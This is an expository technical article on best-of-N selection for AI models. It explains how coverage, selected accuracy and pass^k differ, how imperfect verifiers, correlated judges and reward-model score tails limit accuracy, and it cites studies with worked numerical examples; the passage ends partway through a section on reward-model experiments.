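# Best-of-N selection: what its reliability evidence shows and when validation carries over to deployment

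## What best-of-N selection is and what its success rates measure

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better output from an AI model without retraining it. The *generator*, which is the model with its prompt and settings, answers the same request N times. A second procedure, the *selector*, then keeps one of these answers, which are called *candidates*. The method works for program code, mathematics, formal proofs and chat replies.

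Much of the appeal of best-of-N selection is that several attempts by a cheap model can cost less than one attempt by a better model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct five attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub software issues. They counted an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's tests. DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for a total of $10.80. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. All three models are long out of date, but people still buy extra attempts instead of using a better model, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes the practice as standard.

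### One run, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, with N set to 5. The generator receives the same prompt five times. Its settings leave some randomness in the choice of each word, so five different programs come back:

1. sorts the list and returns the middle element;
2. returns the middle element without sorting;
3. sorts the list and returns the middle element, or the average of the two middle ones if the length is even;
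4. returns the mean;
5. stops with a syntax error.

Only program 3 is correct. Program 1 is nearly correct, but it fails on every list of even length that has two different numbers in the middle. The selector examines all five programs and passes one to the programmer, who never sees the others. The choice depends on the kind of selector.

A perfect checker accepts every correct candidate and no incorrect ones, so it would submit program 3. Few such checkers exist. The closest is the proof checker of a formal language such as Lean, which mechanically confirms each step of a proof. In experiments, researchers often imitate a perfect checker by looking up the answer key, which isn't available in real use.

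A pass/fail *verifier* also accepts or rejects each candidate separately, but it makes mistakes. Suppose the programmer writes three unit tests (small checks of a program's output on known inputs), all using lists of odd length. On the list 9, 1, 2, whose median is 2, program 2 returns 1 and program 4 returns 4, so both fail. Programs 1 and 3 pass all three tests. In Iyengar's model, this selector submits one of the accepted candidates at random, so the programmer has an even chance of receiving the wrong program. If the selector accepts no candidates, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Drawing more candidates would not fix the verifier's mistakes, because the share of accepted candidates that are right (the *precision ceiling*) limits the success rate however large N becomes.

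Real test suites have faults of this sort and the opposite sort. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. They also ran the tests in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of those solutions failed.

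The third kind of selector, the top-score rule, gives every candidate a number and submits the highest. The number may come from a *reward model*, which developers train, usually on human preferences, to score outputs, or from a *judge*, a language model with a prompt that asks it to score or compare them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the rule as follows, where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the N candidates and *r* is the reward model's score:

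*y*\* = the *y*ᵢ with the largest *r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ)

If the reward model gives program 1 a score of 0.81 and program 3 a score of 0.78, perhaps because the shorter program looks cleaner, the programmer gets program 1. Unlike the verifier, this rule always returns a candidate, even when all N are wrong. Liu and colleagues also warn that when the reward model is flawed, a larger N can make results worse because it produces more outputs that score well by exploiting the flaw. This is one form of *overoptimization*.

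### Four success rates

Measuring success requires a *reference label*, the best available measure of whether an output is right, ideally independent of the selector. In the SWE-bench figures above, the same tests selected the output and graded it, so 29.6% is the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed. A developer with a new bug report and no existing tests for it should expect a lower success rate.

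Four different success rates can be defined for a task on which one attempt is right with probability *p*. *Single-sample accuracy* is *p*. *Coverage*, which many papers call pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is right. If the attempts are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. *Selected accuracy* is the probability that the candidate the selector picks is right. It depends on the selector's mistakes, so it can't be calculated from *p* alone. *Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all of k attempts succeed, which is *p*^k under the same assumption of independence. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents (models that act through software tools) in jobs such as customer service, where an agent that succeeds only occasionally is of little use.

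Here are invented results for four programming tasks with five attempts each. The median function is in the third row, and program 1 passed the unit tests.

| Task | Right attempts out of 5 | Right at least once | Selector's pick right | Right all 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse a date | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Merge two lists | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Median of a list | 1 | yes | no | no |
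| Schedule jobs | 0 | no | no | no |
| All four tasks | 45% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The same twenty programs give a single-sample accuracy of 45%, coverage of 75%, selected accuracy of 50% and a pass^5 of 25%. A vendor could truthfully report any of these as "the success rate". Single-sample accuracy measures how often a user who asks once gets a right answer. Coverage supports the claim that the system *can* do the task, in the sense that at least one of its attempts is right. Selected accuracy supports the claim that the system does the task when this particular selector chooses the answer. Only pass^k supports the claim that it does the task every time.

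Iyengar expresses selected accuracy as coverage, the probability that a correct candidate exists, times the probability that the selector picks a correct candidate when there is one. In the table, that is 75% times two thirds, or 50%. Selected accuracy can therefore never exceed coverage, but it can fall below single-sample accuracy. If the tests had also let a wrong program through on the merging task, and the selector had picked it, selected accuracy would have been 25%, lower than if the programmer had asked once and skipped the tests.

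Estimating coverage and pass^k does not require a fresh batch of attempts for every value of k. From n attempts of which c are right, the standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Take the merging task, with three right attempts out of five, and k = 2. Five attempts make ten pairs. Nine of the pairs contain at least one right program and three contain two, so the estimates are 90% for pass@2 and 30% for pass^2.

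These estimates assume that one attempt does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged. Best-of-N therefore makes sense only where the unselected attempts can be discarded. This is easy for programs in a sandbox but difficult for an agent that issues refunds, because the customer would already have the money when the second attempt began.

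Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, met the condition by resetting the database before every attempt. They gave recent models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Two of the models had almost the same single-sample accuracy: 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 57.4% for Kimi-K3, an open-weight model. Kimi-K3 completed 476 of the tasks at least once, against 360 for Astra. Astra completed 231 of them all twenty times, against 68 for Kimi-K3. (Li and colleagues print a higher pass^20 for Kimi-K3, 17.6% where 68 tasks would be 13.4%. Their estimate raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes still earns about a third of a point.)

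Kimi-K3 is much the better model when a good selector is available and failed attempts can be discarded without consequence. Without a selector, the two models appear equal on average, but Astra is much more predictable. It either always succeeded or always failed on three quarters of the tasks, so an operator could learn from a few trial runs which tasks to give it.

### Why average accuracy does not give coverage

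Astra and Kimi-K3 also show that generators with the same average success rate can have very different coverage. As *p* rises, 1 − (1 − *p*)^N climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so getting better at a task that the generator already solves half the time adds little to coverage. Coverage depends mainly on how many tasks have a *p* near zero. Putting the average *p* into the formula treats all tasks as equally hard, which overestimates coverage whenever they are not.

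*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task, which makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. With five attempts, applying the formula to the average gives coverage of 88%, but applying it to each kind of task and then averaging gives 75%. For pass^5, using the average gives too low a figure, 0.5% instead of the true 8%, nearly all of which comes from the easy tasks. The paper's rule is therefore to compute the rate for each task first and then average.

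Iyengar found a much larger gap in real data. Brown and colleagues had used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to sample 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics word problems. The model is far from today's best, but that many answers give an unusually precise estimate of each problem's solve rate. On average, it solved a problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have given coverage of 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems, even with ten tries, so coverage at ten tries could hardly exceed 66% even if it solved all of the other 84.

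### A right answer in the pile

With enough attempts, the model solved most of the 44 problems it had almost never solved. At 10,000 samples, Brown and colleagues measured coverage of 98.4%, or 126 of 128 problems. MATH has no unit tests to pick out the correct answer among those samples, so a common selector is *majority voting*, which submits the most frequent final answer. Iyengar calculates that its accuracy levels off near 43%, or about 55 problems. Brown and colleagues compared majority voting with choosing the answer a reward model scored highest and with weighting the votes by reward scores. Increasing the number of samples a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain in selected accuracy from any of the three methods was less than one percentage point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

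Voting stalls because it favors the answer the generator gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. If the generator gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a hundred samples will contain the right answer with a probability above 99%. The vote will still almost certainly go to the wrong answer, and more samples make that more likely. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves more generally that, as the number of samples grows without bound, the accuracy of voting approaches a limit that depends only on how the generator distributes its answers and, if a reward model's scores weight the votes, on the reward model.

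Brown and colleagues checked by hand whether right answers came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses, using GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school problems. The written reasoning was sound in 96 of the 105 right answers they read. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, it was sound in 11 of 15, and three of the other four answers came from a problem whose answer key was wrong. This is some evidence that rare right answers contain something a better selector could detect, but the check covered only five problems in the hardest group and none from MATH.

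### From measurement to use

People estimate these rates on a *validation set*, labelled cases that were not used in training or selection, to predict the rates in *deployment*, where the system runs on cases nobody has labelled. They expect the two rates to be about the same. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the validation cases and those in deployment. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the system itself, such as fine-tuning, a new prompt or a different generator.

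Even with no shift and no intervention, it is easy to be too confident in a measured success rate. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 outcomes as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while accounting for there being only 20 tasks gave 7.3. More attempts at the same tasks make the estimate for those tasks more precise but give little information about other tasks.

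Best-of-N raises two further questions. The first is how selection affects the evidence. A reward model may rank ordinary outputs well, but the top-score rule submits the output with the highest score, which is the one the reward model is most likely to have overrated. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee accuracy on the outputs that optimization finds. The second question is whether a rate measured on one set of cases, with one generator and one value of N, still holds after any of them changes.

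## Selecting among candidates that pass a check

A pass/fail verifier is the easiest selector to analyse. The accuracy of the selected candidate depends on N, the single-sample accuracy *p*, the verifier's *true-accept rate* *t* (the share of correct candidates it accepts), and its *false-accept rate* *f* (the share of incorrect candidates it accepts).

### The precision ceiling

The probability that a candidate is right and passes the check is *a* = *tp*. The probability that it passes at all is *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*), because some wrong candidates pass too. Iyengar's selector submits one of the accepted candidates at random, which is equivalent to checking the candidates in random order and submitting the first one that passes. The k-th candidate is the first to pass only if the verifier rejects the k − 1 candidates before it. The probability that this happens and that the k-th candidate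 is right is therefore (1 − *s*)^(k − 1) × *a*. Adding this up for k from 1 to N gives

selected accuracy = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N).

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the precision ceiling, which does not depend on N. The second factor is the probability that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. For the median function in the previous section, the unit tests accepted the one right program and one of the four wrong ones. So *p* = 0.2, *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.25, and the ceiling is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, the same as before.

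Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of incorrect ones. The table shows the results for an easier task, where the generator is correct 30% of the time, and a harder one, where it is correct 2% of the time.

| | Easier task (*p* = 0.3) | Harder task (*p* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Right candidates per 1,000 | 300 | 20 |
| Right candidates that pass | 270 | 18 |
| Wrong candidates that pass | 70 | 98 |
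| Selected accuracy, N = 1 | 27% | 2% |
| Selected accuracy, N = 4 | 64% | 6% |
| Precision ceiling | 79% | 16% |

On the harder task, a hundred candidates include a right one 87% of the time, but the selected one is right at most 16% of the time. Although the verifier distinguishes right from wrong equally well on both tasks, the harder task has 49 wrong candidates for every right one, so accepting even a tenth of the wrong ones lets through more wrong answers than right ones. A developer who tested the verifier on easy tasks would find that 79% of accepted answers were right, but the share would be much lower on hard tasks.

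Passing the check multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by *t*/*f*, which is 9 here. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, and odds of 2 to 98 become 18 to 98. The ceiling is above 50% only if *f*/*t* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*). When right answers are rare, this roughly means that the fraction of wrong answers the verifier accepts must be smaller than the fraction of the generator's answers that are right. To reach a 79% ceiling on the harder task, the verifier could accept only about one in 210 wrong candidates.

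Real verifiers can fall far short of this. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, took 414 questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, that the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly less than 30% of the time. Bae turned reward models into pass/fail checks by setting a score threshold that let through 5% of wrong answers (a 5% false-accept rate). With an average of two attempts per question, a perfect checker would have solved 23.3% of the questions. With the reward model ArmorRM, the system solved 1.0% and accepted a wrong answer on 7.8%. The threshold also let through only about 5% of right answers, so passing the check gave no information about whether an answer was right. On hard mathematics problems, a different reward model accepted 54% of right answers at the same false-accept rate, and the system solved 12.6% of the problems and accepted a wrong answer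 on 7.2%. A low false-accept rate alone therefore doesn't show that a verifier is useful, since a verifier can achieve one by rejecting nearly everything.

Like the coverage formula, this one assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply if the generator sees why its earlier attempts failed. It also needs *t* and *f* for the specific task, and these vary a lot between tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but a great many on a few. As with coverage, the safe procedure is to calculate selected accuracy for each task and then average the results.

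False accepts reduce accuracy only slightly when N is small. Iyengar proves that they lower the accuracy of the selected answer by at most N × *f*, where *f* is the false-accept rate, compared with a verifier that has the same true-accept rate and never accepts a wrong answer. With ten candidates and a false-accept rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

### Resampling a weaker model

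In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined whether a weaker model can match a stronger one through repeated attempts when the check is imperfect. They used two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with additional, more thorough tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the reference label. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, then among the strongest available.

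For each model, Stroebl and colleagues estimated the share of accepted programs that were correct. This share is the accuracy the model could reach by selecting from unlimited attempts. It was lower for weaker models. For many of them, it was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

The formula explains most of this. A lower *p* lowers the ceiling even if the verifier treats both models' programs alike. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation for training data that developers filter with a verifier: the less capable the generator, the more wrong answers there are among those accepted. (A stronger model's wrong programs are in fact more likely to pass the tests, as a later section explains, but it writes far fewer of them.)

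The estimates leave out tasks on which none of a model's programs passed. Command Light, the weakest model, had many such tasks even after 1,000 attempts at each. These are presumably its hardest tasks, so its real ceiling is probably lower than the estimate.

Much of the gap came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were right. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

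Stroebl and colleagues could see this problem only because they graded the programs with more tests than they had used to select them. If the same tests are used for selection and grading, every accepted program counts as correct. The measured success rate is then 1 − (1 − *s*)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows. On the harder task in the table above, twenty candidates would produce a measured success rate of 92% and a real one of 14%. The benchmark would seem to show that drawing more candidates solves the task.

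The SWE-bench Lite figures in the previous section come from this kind of measurement, which researchers still use. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a study of code generation, uses all of a problem's public and private tests as its strongest filter, then uses the same tests to decide whether the final program is correct. Its weaker filters, such as the public tests alone, allow a fairer evaluation because the full set of tests can catch some of their mistakes.

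### When wrong answers have a cost

Selected accuracy does not penalize a wrong answer more than a missing one. A wrong answer can be worse in practice, because a programmer may put a program with a hidden bug into use but would know to keep working if given no program.

Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for submitting a right program, none for submitting nothing, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for submitting a wrong one. They took 200 programs for each HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times, and calculated the average score for every limit on the number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model at all. These results would hold even if extra attempts were free.

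Extra attempts can do harm even when each is as good as the last. The first attempt or two at an easy task usually produces a passing program, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues summarize Llama-3.1-8B's results on HumanEval with a simple model. It solves 58% of the tasks with probability 0.87 per attempt and the other 42% with probability 0.13, and the tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Applying the selected-accuracy formula to each group gives these results:

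| Limit on attempts | Right program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 0.472 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 0.461 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 0.445 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.432 |

The success rate in the table rises as more attempts are allowed, but the score is highest at two attempts. With a penalty of 4, a single attempt would be best. The share of submitted programs that are correct falls from 84% with one attempt to 72% with no limit, although the model and tests are the same. Precision measured on single attempts therefore overstates the precision of a system that keeps trying.

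How quickly extra attempts become harmful depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of submitted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama models it rose slowly, so at low penalties the best limit on attempts was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference. They had human-written tests for every task, which a developer with a new problem rarely has. Tests written by a model might reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

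### Filtering a single attempt

With N = 1, the formula reduces to *tp*, which can't exceed *p*. So filtering a single attempt never raises the success rate, and it lowers the rate whenever the verifier rejects a correct answer.

Iyengar measured the loss with a software agent on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of GitHub issues. A language model estimated the probability that each patch, or proposed code change, was correct. Submitting the agent's first patch every time resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only when the estimate was at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, so the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches.

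This comparison leaves out the wrong patches the filter blocked. If it blocked half of them, or about 34 for every 100 issues, and lost about 7 right ones, it would be worth using whenever a wrong patch did more than about a fifth as much harm as a right patch did good. The filter might be a nuisance for a team that reviews every patch anyway, but it could easily be worthwhile for one that merges patches automatically.

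How strict the filter should be also depends on the number of attempts. If there is only one attempt and the filter rejects a correct patch, there is no other patch to use. Many attempts may produce another correct patch, so the precision ceiling becomes the main constraint. Iyengar used a labelled pilot to choose the threshold, which led to no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

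### Asking more judges

Taking a majority vote of several judges reduces errors substantially when the judges' mistakes are independent. If nine independent judges are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But a convincing wrong answer tends to fool many judges, and then a majority vote makes it more likely to be accepted than if one judge had decided.

Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this lowers the precision ceiling. Let *T*ₖ be the probability that a majority of k calls accepts a right answer and *F*ₖ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The ceiling depends on the ratio of true to false accepts, so asking k times instead of once lowers it if and only if

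*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁.

The vote must increase false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts.

In Iyengar's worked example, the generator is right 40% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and fool a judge 75% of the time, while the other 40% fool a judge 5% of the time. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over a very large number of calls accepts all the convincing ones, or 60%. If judges always accept 90% of the right answers and never accept the rest, voting doesn't change how many right answers are accepted, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every right answer has a 60% chance of acceptance on each call, voting raises the acceptance of right answers from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the extra false accepts.

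Results with real judges depended on the benchmark. Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to compare one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Moving from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, which satisfies the condition for harm. But the harm was slight. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though its average stayed at about 72%, and selected accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

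On GPQA, nine judge calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. Selected accuracy improved by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with sixteen and 4.8 with sixty-four. A prediction based on the judges' average accept rates would have overestimated the gain with sixty-four candidates at 10 points, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

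Even on GPQA, when each call cost as much as generating another answer, the money was better spent on more candidates and fewer than nine calls for each.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

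effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.391).

For nine judges the result is 2.18, and adding more judges with the same average correlation can never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for any group of equally accurate judges whose errors are positively correlated.

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since a third of the pairs were those on which the annotators had disagreed most. But the panel was also equivalent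 to only two independent judges on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two replies. A developer who assumes that a unanimous verdict from nine judges is almost certainly right will therefore accept many more wrong answers than expected.

### Better verifiers and proof checkers

These results leave room for large gains from a more accurate verifier. On the harder task in the first table, cutting the false-accept rate from 10% to 1% would raise the ceiling from 16% to 65%, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise it to 95%. *T1* (2025) uses external tools to filter out small models' wrong solutions. It proves that, in the simple case where the generator is right half the time, a verifier that is better at recognizing wrong answers makes best-of-N more likely to return a right one for any N of at least 2.

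*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a language-model judge improves with a finer scoring scale, repeated evaluation, and separate scores for each criterion. The better judge also improved best-of-N selection on long agent tasks. This is compatible with the failure of repeated judging on MATH-500, because repetition averages out a judge's random errors but not the mistakes it makes every time.

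Proof checkers, which Brown and colleagues describe as more comprehensive than unit tests, can reduce *f* to zero. This raises the ceiling to 100% and makes selected accuracy 1 − (1 − *tp*)^N. With a hundred candidates for the harder task, selected accuracy is then 84% instead of 16%. If the checker rejects some right proofs, the generator just needs more attempts, unless the checker rejects every right proof the generator can produce. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but don't know whether it occurs in practice.

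This guarantee covers only the formal statement that the checker receives. Suppose someone translates a conjecture into Lean and accidentally adds a condition that no number satisfies. The resulting theorem is vacuously true, and the generator may quickly find a valid proof of it. The checker correctly accepts the proof, but the original conjecture remains open. For a user who wanted the conjecture proved, this is a false accept, and drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them will rely on the mistake. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

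Most tasks have no formal statement to check. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of best-of-N assume an accurate verifier, although unit tests miss edge cases and checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognize only some of the valid answers. Checks on proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are also imperfect. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for research in economic theory, describes having one model try to break another's claims. It treats a claim that survives as better supported but not proved, because a false lemma that both models accept would go undetected.

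## Selecting the candidate with the highest score

The top-score rule submits the candidate with the highest score, so it can distinguish between candidates that would all pass a pass/fail check. N almost entirely determines how strongly the rule favors high-scoring outputs. Whether those outputs are better depends on which answers receive the highest scores.

### How selection changes the mix of outputs

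Rank every output the generator might give to a prompt by its score, and let *u* be the share of outputs that score no higher than a particular one. An output at the 90th percentile has *u* = 0.9. The winner among N candidates lies at or below *u* only if all N candidates do, which has probability *u*^N. Differentiating this gives the weight that selection puts on outputs at *u*:

weight = N × *u*^(N − 1).

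A weight of 1 means that an output is as common after selection as before. Selection can make an output at most N times as common. With N = 16, outputs above the 83rd percentile of scores become more common and those below it become rarer. The outputs with the very highest scores become 16 times as common, while those at the median become about 2,000 times rarer.

Selection can only return an output that the generator already produces. By the coverage formula, an output of probability *q* appears at least once among N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^N. This applies equally to a correct proof and to a wrong answer that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

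The winner outscores a fresh output from the same generator with probability N/(N + 1). The N candidates and the fresh output are all equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh output has it with probability 1/(N + 1).

A common measure of how far selection moves the generator's outputs is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For each output, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, then average these logarithms over the outputs that selection returns. The result is zero if selection changes nothing. For the top-score rule, the logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log *u*, and the average of log *u* for the winner is −1/N. With natural logarithms, this gives

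KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | Win rate against a fresh output | KL divergence | Outputs become more common above this percentile | Chance of drawing a one-in-1,000 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 63 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 83 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 94 | 6.2% |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 | 99.3 | 64.1% |

None of these numbers depends on what the score measures. A selector that scored outputs at random would have the same win rates, judged by its own scores. If a vendor reports that best-of-16 wins 94% of comparisons according to the reward model that made the selection, the figure follows from N alone and is not evidence of quality.

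Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL formula, which researchers have often treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. The derivations above assume that no two candidates tie, which fails when the generator can produce the same output twice. Their example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad one only if all N candidates are bad, which has probability 1/2^N. Selection can at most double the probability of the good output, so the true KL divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.93 at N = 1,024 and keeps growing. The win rate levels off at 0.75 if a tie counts as half a win, because a fresh output is as good as the winner half the time.

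The KL formula is nearly exact when every individual output is improbable, as is typical of long written answers. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 16 and outputs with probabilities of at most one in a million, that is less than 0.0005. The error matters for short answers. Coarse scores also limit how much selection can change the output distribution. If a judge gives its top mark to a tenth of all outputs and the system breaks ties at random, no output can become more than ten times as common as it was before selection, however many candidates the system generates.

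### Which answers get the highest scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats top-score selection on tasks with right and wrong answers as a contest between the highest-scoring right candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. The system submits a right answer only if the right candidate scores higher.

If two candidates are each right with probability *p*, independently of each other, both are right with probability *p*² and exactly one is right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If a right answer outscores a wrong one with probability *A*, selecting the higher-scoring candidate gives an accuracy of *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*A*. This is higher than the single-candidate accuracy *p* exactly when *A* is above one half, meaning that right answers outscore wrong ones more often than not.

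With thousands of candidates, the usual case stops mattering. The best right candidate and the best wrong candidate both come from the far upper end, or upper tail, of their score distributions. If the right answers' tail dominates, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows, and if the wrong answers' tail dominates, it approaches zero. Since the typical comparison and the extreme one can have different winners, Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns:

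| | Right answers dominate the upper tail | Wrong answers dominate the upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers usually outscore wrong ones** | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| **Wrong answers usually outscore right ones** | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

If the two distributions are identical, accuracy approaches some value in between, but real scores will rarely match that closely. Some tests give a reward model one right and one wrong answer and count how often it scores the right one higher. Such a test estimates only *A*, so it cannot distinguish a selector that keeps improving with N from one that fails on almost every attempt when N is large enough.

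Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ for right answers, and μ₀ and σ₀ for wrong ones. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N), so the standard deviation matters more as N grows. When N is large enough, the highest score will usually come from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls as N grows if μ₁ > μ₀ and σ₀ > σ₁, that is, if right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. This is plausible because wrong answers range from gibberish to polished reasoning with one mistake.

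Setting the two highest scores equal and solving for N gives the approximate crossover:

N\* = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)).

For example, let right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives exp(1 / (2 × 0.25)) = e², or about 7. This is a leading-order estimate, which keeps only the largest term in the approximation for each maximum. It also ignores how many of the candidates are right, and Yano and colleagues say that it is not the exact best N. Integrating numerically for a generator that is right half the time gives the actual accuracy:

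| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 75% | 97% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Selected accuracy | 50% | 61% | 65% | 61% | 50% | 21% |

Accuracy peaks at N = 5 and is nearly as high at N = 7. By N = 64, selection is no more accurate than a single attempt, and at N = 1,024 it is much less accurate, even though half the candidates are correct. The average score of the selected answer rises throughout, so a developer who monitored only scores would see steady improvement.

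Even when right answers dominate the upper tail, the error rate can fall slowly as N grows. With a perfect checker and *p* = 0.5, each extra candidate halves the error rate, but with Gaussian scores the error rate falls roughly as a power of N. If right and wrong answers have the same mean score and the right answers' standard deviation is 1.2 times the wrong answers', Yano and colleagues' formula implies that a tenfold increase in N cuts the error rate by a factor of less than three.

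### Tail contests in real reward models

Yano and colleagues simulated Gaussian scores and found all four patterns where the theory predicted them. This confirms the algebra, but it can't show that real scores behave the same way. To test real scores, they used answers that Brown and colleagues had collected, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a generator. Six reward models scored the answers. For each N, Yano and colleagues repeatedly drew N answers at random, selected the one with the highest score and checked whether it was correct.

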